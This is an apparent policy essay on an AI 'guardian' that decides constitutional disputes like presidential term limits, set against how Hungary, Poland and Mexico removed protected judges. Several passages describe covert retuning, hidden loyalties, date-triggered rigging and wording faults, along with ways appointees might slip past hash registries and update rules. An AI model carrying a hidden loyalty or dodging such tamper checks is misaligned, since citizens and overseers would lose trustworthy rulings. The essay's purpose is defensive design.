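Even accurate corrections can bias the guardian. Suppose it gets 10 of its first 60 rulings wrong, five in the government's favour and five against. The agency investigates only the cases the government lost, finds the five errors and repairs their causes. Each repair is correct, but every remaining error now favours the government. To prevent this, the law could give the opposition an equal right to propose repairs and require each update to deal with all faults that either side has proved.

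### Six ways to allow repairs

| Design | Longest wait for an honest repair | What the president's side could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, then an open contest | Three years | Getting a compliant successor chosen |
| Updates take effect after the next election | A full electoral term | Planting a favour for the party's next president |
| Updates don't apply to pending cases | 60 days, but too late for cases already filed | Delaying a petition until the update is in force |
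| Appeal to a human court | Perhaps a few weeks | Packing that court |
| Constitutional amendment | Months or years | Amending the term limit itself |
| Fresh copies that vote | None for faults of wording, but no cure for deeper ones | Influencing what the copies read |

Delaying updates until after the next election works particularly well for enforcing term limits. A president seeking to exceed the limit needs a favourable ruling before that election, so an update approved now would come too late to help. The delay offers less protection against a dominant party, which expects to be in office when the update takes effect.

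The president's lawyers could exploit the rule on pending cases, because they choose when to file. The republic could instead assign cases by the date of the underlying facts, so that the guardian in office when a presidential term began would decide how that term counts. The president could not then gain by waiting, but the republic would have to keep guardians from several years earlier in working order.

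An amendment changes the text the guardian reads without changing the guardian. Americans have used amendments to overturn Supreme Court rulings. In 1795 the Eleventh Amendment reversed *Chisholm v. Georgia*, a 1793 ruling that let citizens of one state sue another state in federal court. Overturning an 1895 decision against the federal income tax took 18 years. An amendment is therefore a poor remedy for an urgent fault, although it has the best claim to public consent.

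Forethought describes how to use fresh copies to keep an institution's values from drifting. As in MacAskill's plan, the institution brings the original AI back from storage, but it starts several copies for each important decision. It gives each copy a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies can comment on which summaries are fair, discuss the decision and vote. If they disagree only because of the order in which they heard the arguments, which shouldn't matter, a cautious institution can choose an option that is imperfect but not catastrophic.

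A frozen guardian without memory already starts every case afresh, so the republic would gain mainly from the varied summaries. Suppose unlucky wording makes one ruling in five wrong. If 15 copies each read an independently worded version of the case, the majority will be wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. However, all the copies have the same weights, so if a fault appears however the case is worded, all 15 will repeat it.

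Volokh suggests keeping several designs available, partly to have an alternative if one proves too easy to exploit. The republic could choose a reserve guardian in the same contest as the first, publish its hash and switch to it if someone proves a serious fault in the first. A reserve from a different maker would be less likely to share that fault. Because its hash would already be public, nobody could tailor the reserve to a later case. But if the reserve's ruling on that case would favour the president, the president's allies would have a reason to look for a fault in the guardian in office.

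### Which changes count as maintenance?

Medical device regulators face a milder version of this problem, since a manufacturer may want to improve an AI system after approval. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows a manufacturer to change an approved device without a supplemental application if the change is consistent with a plan the regulator has already approved.

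The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a change control plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

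The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes a "substantial modification" from other changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The law then treats the modified system as a new one that needs its own assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

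Some changes to an AI system are hard to classify. CERRE imagines a company that uses AI to screen job applicants and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether this triggers new duties depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce its later duties by making that assessment broad. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

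A guardian's selectors could exploit the same flexibility. If the plan allowed "periodic retraining to reflect legal developments", the president's appointees could use that clause to carry out almost any retuning. A safer plan would rule out changes to the weights or the prompt and define each permitted change by a test that outsiders can run. For example, the agency could patch the program that opens filings if the model still received exactly the same text in every earlier case, which anyone could confirm by comparing hashes of the text. As the lottery fraud showed, a program that passes its tests can still be rigged to act differently on a chosen date, so the old program should keep running on an isolated machine for comparison.

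CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system's risk score affects how other systems monitor patients. A permitted update to the first system can make the others less reliable even though nobody has changed them. The guardian would face the same risk if ministries used AI to prepare the certificates it reads, because its manifest would not cover the ministries' systems.

Caputo proposes requiring American agencies to update their public documentation, give notice and explain the expected effect whenever they make a "material model change". An update would be material if it significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. A change in the model's basic architecture might also warrant closer scrutiny. Minor updates would only be recorded in a change log. He argues that an agency whose new model applies a different standard has amended its rule, even if the rule's text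 stays the same.

Caputo would set a numerical threshold in advance, such as a change in the share of disability claims that the agency approves. This suits an agency that decides thousands of claims, but one altered ruling among the guardian's 40 would move the rate by only 2.5 percentage points. His test for changes in reasoning would be more useful. Technicians would run a fixed set of cases through the old and new versions and compare both the answers and the activity inside the models. Notice by itself would not stop a retuning, but it would prevent the agency from describing the retuning as routine maintenance and keeping it quiet.

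### Certifying that an update does no harm

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a statistical method for checking that an updated model is no worse than the old one. Let ρ be the share of cases on which the two versions disagree, and Δ the new version's error rate minus the old one's. When the versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Only disagreements can affect Δ, so Δ cannot be greater than ρ.

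The operator chooses a tolerance, ε, and an acceptable chance of a false verdict, δ. The method issues a certificate once it can show that Δ is less than ε, or an alarm once it can show Δ is above zero. The chance that it ever gives a false verdict is at most δ, even if the operator checks the results continuously and stops as soon as they seem favourable.

In the first stage, both models run on the same cases, and nobody supplies the right answers. If the models disagree rarely enough, the update passes. Otherwise an expert gives the right answer, or label, for a sample of the disagreements. The number of labels needed grows with ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for an auditor who ignores where the models disagree. If ρ is 10 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, these come to 100 and 1,000 labels, before adjusting for the confidence required. Balachandran proves that no method can do much better.

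In more than 14,000 simulated audits of 785 pairs of models, 56 per cent of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Audits that reached the second stage needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case. The method detected harmful updates with a power of 98.6 per cent and raised no false alarms. One harmful update compressed part of the model to make it more efficient. An engineer might have thought this safe, but it typically reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points.

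The republic would have trouble using this method because its guardian hears so few cases. Suppose a proposed version agrees with the old one on all 120 rulings from a full term. Even if those cases were a random sample of future ones, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the disagreement rate would be 2.5 per cent, or one case a year, and that case could be the president's. The council could add invented cases, and about 300 without a disagreement would bring the limit down to 1 per cent. But somebody would have to write them, and the result would apply only to real disputes that resemble them.

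Labels are a bigger problem, because the method assumes that each case has a right answer that an expert can supply, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text that someone has to judge. Lawyers may agree that a president who has served two full terms cannot have a third, but disagree about whether eight months as acting president count as a term. If the government's lawyers supplied the answers, a version retuned in the president's favour would score better than the original, and the method would correctly certify that the retuning had caused no regression by that standard.

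The parties could write an answer key when they install the guardian, before anyone knows whom it will hurt. They might publish 500 cases on which they agree and leave out any they dispute. A certificate based on this key would cover only the settled part of the law, not the contested part, where a president has most to gain. The first stage needs no key, so the council could still list every contested case on which the two versions disagree and ask the agency to explain each one.

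The guarantee also concerns averages, so an update with a 1 per cent tolerance may still get a particular case wrong. Balachandran allows separate certificates for different kinds of cases, but a president might seek a third term only once a decade, so real cases of that kind would never provide enough data for a certificate.

Small losses can also add up. The method can cover an unlimited series of updates without increasing the total chance of a false certificate. But if each of ten updates may be one percentage point worse than the last, the final version may be ten points worse than the first. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that seeks clearance because its device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that the regulator originally cleared or approved, not one altered under a change plan. The council could likewise compare every proposed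 update with the guardian the panel first installed.

### A flaw found a month before the ruling

Suppose the president files a petition in month 19 and the ruling is due in month 20. A university testing the public weights then finds that the guardian doesn't count a term, however long it lasted, if the filings call it a "caretaker" term. The petition uses that word throughout for the president's first term. The label has some basis, because the president spent the first few months of that term as acting president.

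In the first republic, an update needs the council's approval and a 60-day public test, and it cannot apply to pending cases. The vendor writes a genuine fix within days and the council approves it. But the test ends in month 21, a month after the ruling, and the fix could not have applied to the petition anyway because it was already pending. The flawed guardian therefore lets the president stand, although later petitioners get the right answer. Removing the test and the rule on pending cases would allow the fix to apply in this case, but the agency could then use an invented flaw to retune the guardian just as quickly.

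A second republic allows an appeal to a human court. The opposition shows that replacing "caretaker" with "first" reverses the ruling, and an honest court could correct it in time for the election. But if the president has packed the court, an appeal gives the president a second chance to win even when the guardian rules correctly. The law could limit the court to ordering the same guardian to rehear the case on a neutrally worded statement of facts. A packed court could then refuse to correct the flawed ruling, but it could not write one that favours the president.

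In the third republic, 15 fresh copies of the guardian decide each case. The president's lawyers write the summary for five of them, the opposition for another five, and court clerks for the rest. The president's lawyers describe a "caretaker" term, and the five copies that read their summary rule for the president. If the clerks use neutral language, the other ten rule against, and nobody has to repair the guardian. This works only if the republic adopted the procedure from the start, because introducing it in month 19 would itself be a retuning.

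The third design handles this flaw best, but it would fail if the guardian ignored every term that began with an acting presidency, whatever the filings called it, and so would a new hearing before the same guardian. The republic would then have to accept a wrong ruling or let people overrule the guardian, and the president might control those people. A repair channel that could fix a deep fault within a month could also be abused that quickly, so a republic that fears its president more than its guardian's mistakes should probably do without one. A reserve guardian chosen at the start would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the president's side can't decide when to switch to it.

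### Keeping retired guardians

When someone discovers a fault, the republic also has to decide which earlier rulings to reopen. Caputo points out that setting aside every decision made with a faulty system may harm many people whom the fault never affected. If investigators can still run the old guardian, they can repeat each past case without the suspect wording and reopen only those where the ruling changes.

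A written record cannot replace the model for this purpose. Ku and Siddiqui note that a record shows what the system decided, but finding out what it would have decided on different facts requires access to the system. A substitute model can mislead investigators in a consistent direction. When Ku and Siddiqui compared a retired model with its recommended replacement, 19 decisions changed, 18 of them from approval to refusal.

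The law does not currently ensure that old models remain available. According to Ku and Siddiqui, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but not to keep the model running. A model's retirement date can also vary by seller. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's own services in February 2026 but remained on Google Cloud for longer.

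In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still withdraws old models from use, because the cost and complexity of running them for the public grow roughly in line with their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely, but made an exception for Opus 3 and made no similar commitment for future models.

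A vendor's promise to preserve a guardian's weights is weak protection for rulings that may matter for decades, because the vendor may not last that long. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic disappears. The republic should not depend on the vendor at all. It could require several institutions to store every retired guardian with its prompt, software and complete case files, and to keep enough of the original chips to run it. Each year, they could rerun a few old cases and compare the results with the published rulings, to catch damaged files or failing machines while another institution still had a working copy.

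## How do these commitments compare with judicial tenure under pressure?

Since 2010, governments in Hungary, Poland and Mexico have removed large numbers of judges whose tenure the law protected. Dismissing a judge over a particular ruling would have been plainly illegal, so they changed the general rules on who could serve and applied the new rules to judges already in office.

### Early retirement in Hungary

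In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to write a new constitution. A year later they proposed cutting judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, wrote to the prime minister on the morning of the vote and asked him to stop the change, but parliament adopted it.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) reproduces Hungarian judges' protests against a new retirement age. The judges calculated that it would end the careers of 274 judges in 2012, a tenth of the country's total. Of the first 228 who would have to leave, 121 helped to run or supervise the courts. The only reason the judges could find for putting a retirement age in the constitution was that nobody would then be able to challenge it before the Constitutional Court.

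The European Commission, the EU's executive, sued Hungary for age discrimination after it lowered the retirement age for judges. In *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its ruling in *Commission v Hungary*. The court accepted that Hungary could aim for a uniform retirement age and more openings for young lawyers, but found the law a poor way to achieve either. The judges had expected to work until 70, and they got no transition period and a pension at least 30 per cent below their salary. By contrast, Hungary was raising the general retirement age from 62 to 65 over eight years. Eight age groups of judges would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so openings for young lawyers would soon become scarce.

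The EU court expedited the case and ruled in five months, on 6 November 2012, but the first judges had been required to leave by 30 June. Hungary's own Constitutional Court had struck down the provisions in July, also after the first departures, according to the Hungarian Government's *EU court rules Hungary retirement law for judges discriminatory*. A 2013 law set the retirement age at 65, phased it in over ten years, and let the retired judges return or take compensation. The European Commission (2013) then closed the case. Many judges took the compensation, and those who had led courts could get those posts back only if nobody had filled them.

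### Baka's removal and return

Baka lost his own post even faster. Parliament had elected him to a six-year term in 2009, and the law required him to give an opinion on bills that affected the courts. In April 2011 a Fidesz politician said the new constitution would change the Supreme Court's name but not its president. In July the government assured the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutions, that it would not use transitional rules to cut terms short improperly.

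On 3 November 2011 Baka told parliament that its planned system of court administration gave one official excessive powers. Within three weeks, members of parliament had proposed ending his term. Parliament approved this on 28 November, and he lost the presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. A new rule required candidates for the post to have served five years as a judge in Hungary. This excluded Baka, because his 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

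The constitution's transitional rules ended his term, so he could not contest the decision in a Hungarian court. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right of access to a court. It reasoned that if the measure removing an official could also bar him from challenging it, governments could escape review by writing each dismissal into a special law. The court also found a violation of his freedom of expression and awarded him 70,000 euros in damages. His term would have ended a year before the judgment, and he never regained the presidency.

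The judgment also required general reforms. According to Amnesty International Hungary (2026), European governments have supervised these reforms since 2017 and passed a resolution in March 2022 over the lack of progress. In 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, still doubted whether the planned reforms would let a court review the removal of Baka's successors.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won its own two-thirds majority. In June parliament retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post (Gizińska, *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, 2026). A further amendment in July ended President Tamás Sulyok's term. According to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026), it also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four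 of them from 1 September. The court refused to intervene, holding that the petitions in effect asked it to review the content of a constitutional amendment, which it may not do (Verfassungsblog, *Constitutional Politics in Action*, 2026).

On 11 August parliament elected Baka as Sulyok's successor. He had defended the removals, saying that a country under the rule of law could not use such measures but that Hungary had become "a captured state under Orbán" (Scottish Legal News, *Former ECtHR judge appointed Hungary president after criticising Orbán’s attacks on judiciary*). Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan lacked due process safeguards and resembled what Fidesz had done. I-CONnect's *Hungary’s Constitutional Boomerang* argues that the earlier rulings show Magyar how to reform the courts lawfully, with transition periods, a gradual timetable and compensation for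 the judges.

A republic with an AI guardian could face the same dilemma. If a president's allies installed a guardian with a hidden loyalty, the next government would have to keep it until the guardian's term ended or break the promise not to interfere. A provision in the original law would help if it allowed early replacement once tampering was proved to a body that neither side controlled.

### Poland's judges return to work

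Poland's government had no two-thirds majority, so it used an ordinary statute. A law in force from 3 April 2018 lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. Judges who had already reached 65 had to leave on 4 July unless the president of the republic let them stay. He did not have to give reasons, and no court could review his choice. The law affected almost a third of the court, including its First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, who had a constitutionally guaranteed six-year term and kept coming to work.

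The European Commission sued in October and asked for interim measures, which are orders that apply until the final judgment. The first order came that month, less than four months after the judges had to leave. On 17 December the court confirmed that Poland had to suspend the law, keep the judges in their old posts on the same terms, appoint no replacements and report every month. Poland had dropped the changes by the end of the year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland’s Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc’s top court rules*.

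The final judgment in *Commission v Poland* followed in June 2019. *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) explains that a state may apply a lower retirement age to sitting judges only if it has a legitimate aim, acts proportionately and leaves the public no reasonable doubt about the national court's neutrality. The president's unlimited discretion made the Court of Justice suspect that standardizing retirement ages was not the real aim.

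The Polish judges fared better than the Hungarian ones mainly because the EU Court of Justice suspended the changes before replacements could settle into the judges' posts. Poland did not always comply so quickly. In 2021 the same court fined it a million euros a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber that punished judges.

### Mexico puts its judges to a vote

Mexico went much further in September 2024, when it amended its constitution so that voters would elect every judge. The government argued that this would rid the courts of corruption and nepotism. In June 2025 voters filled about 2,600 posts, including roughly half the federal judiciary and all nine seats on the Supreme Court, which previously had 11. Turnout was about 13 per cent. The amendment scheduled the election of the remaining federal judges for 2027.

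Sitting judges could run for election. Three Supreme Court justices ran and won, while the other eight declined to run. Lower courts had tried to stop the reform. In October 2024 one judge ordered President Claudia Sheinbaum to remove the amendment from the official gazette, and she refused. Congress then amended the constitution again to bar challenges to constitutional amendments. A few days later, in November, a proposal in the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the reform fell one vote short of the eight it needed.

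In both Hungary and Mexico, a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution overrode the tenure rules. In Poland, the government lacked that majority and had to retreat. A ban on retuning would have the same weakness if a two-thirds majority could repeal it, although the repeal would at least be public.

### Do written protections predict independence?

Three countries are too few to show whether tenure rules usually work. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, tested this with data on constitutions around the world. Some earlier studies had found a close link between the written rules and independence in practice, while others had found none.

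They looked for six features in each constitution: a declaration that courts are independent, life tenure, protected pay, a selection process that no single politician controls, a removal process that is similarly hard to control, and a short list of grounds for removal. They then compared these features with an estimate, combining several existing ratings, of how independent each country's courts were in practice.

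Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. Both are probably needed because a president could otherwise choose judges for their loyalty or dismiss those who were fairly selected. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions check the executive. This evidence suggests that Hamilton overestimated the importance of protecting judges' pay.

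The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because countries that already respect their judges may also write better rules. In 2020 the economists Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that, within the EU, countries with stronger formal guarantees tended to have courts that were less independent in practice. They suspected that cultural traits, such as how far people trust strangers, explain much of this. Countries with little trust may need more rules and still have less independent courts.

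For a guardian, the contest corresponds to the rule for selecting judges, and the ban on retuning corresponds to the rule for removing them. If the finding about judges also applies to guardians, neither the contest nor the ban will have much effect without the other.

### Tenure and technical commitments side by side

Freezing, hashing, threshold approval and a registry serve a different purpose from judicial tenure. The table compares these technical commitments with tenure, assuming that no law yet makes them binding.

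| | Judicial tenure | Technical commitments without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat does it block? | Dismissal or a pay cut over rulings | Changing the guardian without leaving evidence |
| Can the public see a breach? | Yes, if a judge leaves; no, if a judge gives in to private pressure | Yes, if outsiders can re-run every ruling |
| Who can complain? | The judge, if some court will hear the case | Anyone who can compute a hash, but no court has to listen |
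| Who enforces it? | National courts and sometimes foreign ones | The guardian's computers, which the agency may control |
| What is the remedy? | Reinstatement or money, often years later | Reloading the original from a copy |
| What does a breach cost the government? | Criticism, lawsuits and perhaps foreign funds | Embarrassment |
| How does the protection end? | Retirement, the end of a term or a change in the law | The end of a term, or sooner if the agency switches to other machines |

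Deterring a breach takes both a good chance of discovery and a penalty. Breaches of tenure are rarely hard to discover. People in Hungary knew that Baka had lost his post and roughly why, but the damages came four and a half years later, and the state paid them. The technical commitments make discovery likely but attach no penalty to a breach.

### Pressure that nobody feels

Baka could object to his removal because he knew what was happening. He wrote letters, spoke in parliament and took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, and hundreds of colleagues understood the threat to themselves. A retuned guardian makes no such protest, because its weights contain no record of their earlier values. If asked whether it had been altered, it could only guess. Nobody protests on its behalf either, unless someone outside checks for changes.

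The guardian compares better than the judge in at least one respect, because changes to it are easier to detect. A minister can telephone a judge privately, and a judge who gives in has every reason to keep quiet. No examination could establish whether a judge reasons the same way in month 20 as in month one. For a guardian, comparing hashes of its weights from those two months shows whether anyone has changed them. The result isn't open to argument, because each hash is a string of 64 characters and the two either match or don't, whereas people can argue about whether Hungary wanted a uniform retirement age or a friendlier court.

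A president also needs far fewer steps to change an AI guardian than a court. Hungary had to retire 274 people and find successors whose future votes it could only predict. Suppose a president replaces five members of a nine-member court, and each new judge independently has an 80 per cent chance of voting as the president hopes. If the other four vote against the president, the chance that all five new judges vote the president's way is 33 per cent. With a guardian, the president's appointees can test a change before making it, and that single change affects every later ruling.

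The same property makes the damage easier to repair. Those of Hungary's judges who came back found other people in their leadership posts. A republic that kept an exact, unaltered copy of its guardian could reload it within hours and rerun every case the altered version had decided. No court can rehear its old cases with the judges it would have had. But reloading the guardian won't undo an election, and a president who has already won a third term would be hard to remove. As in Poland, the remedy has to come before anyone acts on the altered version's decision.

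Hungary and Poland both attacked judicial tenure through a general rule that sounded neutral, and hashes don't protect against that method. The republic's parliament could decide that no public body may run an AI model more than two years old, or that every model must pass a new security test by March. Either rule might be sensible for hospitals and tax offices, but it would also retire the guardian early. The principle in the Polish judgment suggests applying new technical standards only to guardians installed after the law passes, unless there is a compelling reason to include existing ones.

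### Putting the law behind the hash

Popotas describes a related dispute over court software, *Rowicz*, which concerns the automated system, controlled by the executive, that assigns Polish cases to judges. In March 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU's court, concluded that EU law permits random allocation by computer if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference, but does not permit national rules that let someone reassign a case from one judge to others without criteria or reasons. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and the software only assigns cases, but the advocate general treated control of court software as a question of judicial independence.

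If a law simply voided rulings from unregistered versions of the guardian, the agency could exploit it to overturn rulings against the president. A technician could make a harmless change to the guardian before the president's case, and someone would report the mismatch only if the president lost, voiding the ruling. To prevent this, the law could require institutions with independent copies to run the case on the registered version and make that result binding automatically.

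The law also has to settle what happens between a void ruling and a valid one. If the question were left open, the president might register as a candidate and challenge the courts to intervene. A better rule would keep anyone who has served two terms off the ballot until a registered version of the guardian rules otherwise, so that delay and confusion would hurt the president's chances of running.

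Courts usually restrict who may sue, partly to avoid a flood of weak claims. That is a minor concern here because a court can quickly check an alleged mismatch by hashing the file, while a claim that a judge is biased can take months to examine. Parliament could therefore let any citizen bring a claim of mismatch. The judgment in Baka's case also suggests that a law that changes or replaces the guardian should never be able to bar complaints about itself.

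Criminal penalties are unlikely to deter a president who expects to control the prosecutors, but they may deter the technicians who would do the retuning. If outsiders re-run every ruling, discovery is almost certain, so even a moderate penalty could outweigh a bribe. The technicians are also the only people sure to notice a retuning as it happens, so the law should protect anyone who refuses or reports an order to retune. It should also rule out a presidential pardon and pause the time limit for prosecution while the president is in office.

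### A promise from one state to another

A parliament can repeal a domestic law it has passed, so a state could strengthen its promise not to retune the guardian by also making it to other states. Neighbours sometimes care a great deal about each other's term limits. In 2015, West African leaders discussed a two-term limit for presidents across the region, but dropped the idea when Togo and the Gambia objected.

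*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way for states to make promises about their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent obeys the state that deploys it but refuses any action that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal responds to several obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. Checking how a rival uses its agents may expose secrets, a leading state may later break its promise to share AI's benefits, and agents may exploit loopholes in a treaty's wording. If the treaty constrains the agents themselves, each state has less need to monitor the other's orders to them.

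The proposal would make a state legally responsible for what its agents do, without treating the agents as legal persons. The agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. The article acknowledges that the scheme depends on solving technical and legal problems that nobody has fully solved.

A guardian is not quite such an agent, because it issues rulings that other people act on. But its manifest could be part of a treaty. Two republics could each publish their guardian's weights, deposit the manifest with the other, and re-run the other's rulings. This would be much easier than monitoring military agents, because constitutional cases are few and mostly public.

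States could also have treaty-following AI agents manage the agency's servers. These agents could refuse to load an unregistered version of the guardian, no matter who gave the order. However, a president who can retune the guardian can probably retune the agents too. The foreign government would then have to verify the agents as well, perhaps on servers that also hold sensitive material, and the problem of secrecy would return.

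A treaty may be most valuable for the penalty it adds. Around €10.4 billion of EU money for Hungary was still frozen in May 2026, according to Wahl, and Magyar's government wanted it released. The EU loses this leverage once it pays. I-CONnect argues that the EU released Poland's funds too early, in return for political promises, and then had little influence when a new president could veto the deeper reforms. A treaty about guardians should therefore pay in instalments, each released only if the guardian's latest rulings match the registered version.

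### Would officials obey?

A sceptic could reply that these protections matter little, because tenure and hashes both depend on officials' willingness to obey. Hungarian judges' legal protection failed when parliament rewrote the law. Sheinbaum ignored a judge's order and stayed in office. If the republic's electoral commission prints the president's name on the ballot despite the guardian's ruling, even a perfect record of the guardian's weights will not stop it.

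That is true in the extreme case, but most officials don't decide in isolation. An election official who refuses an illegal order alone may lose the job without stopping the order, while one who expects colleagues to refuse too is much safer. Barry Weingast, who co-wrote the account of the English Crown's debts, argued in 1997 that constitutions restrain rulers partly by helping citizens agree on what counts as a violation, so they can resist together. A change to judges' retirement age is a poor signal of a violation because a government can always offer a respectable reason for it. A mismatched hash is a much better signal, since officials from rival parties can each check it and know that the others will get the same answer.

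Melton and Ginsburg found that authoritarian regimes were one of the settings where written rules had the strongest effect. This also counts against the strongest form of the objection, because if written rules had no effect on rulers who don't want to obey, they should matter least in those regimes.

Replacing a constitutional court with a guardian removes one group of people who might resist. Gersdorf could keep going to her office after the government told her she had retired, and newspapers could photograph her doing it. A guardian couldn't resist in this way, because it would run whatever file the technicians loaded. The republic would therefore depend more on its technicians, its electoral commission and whoever held the other copies, and it should give those people the secure posts it once gave its judges.
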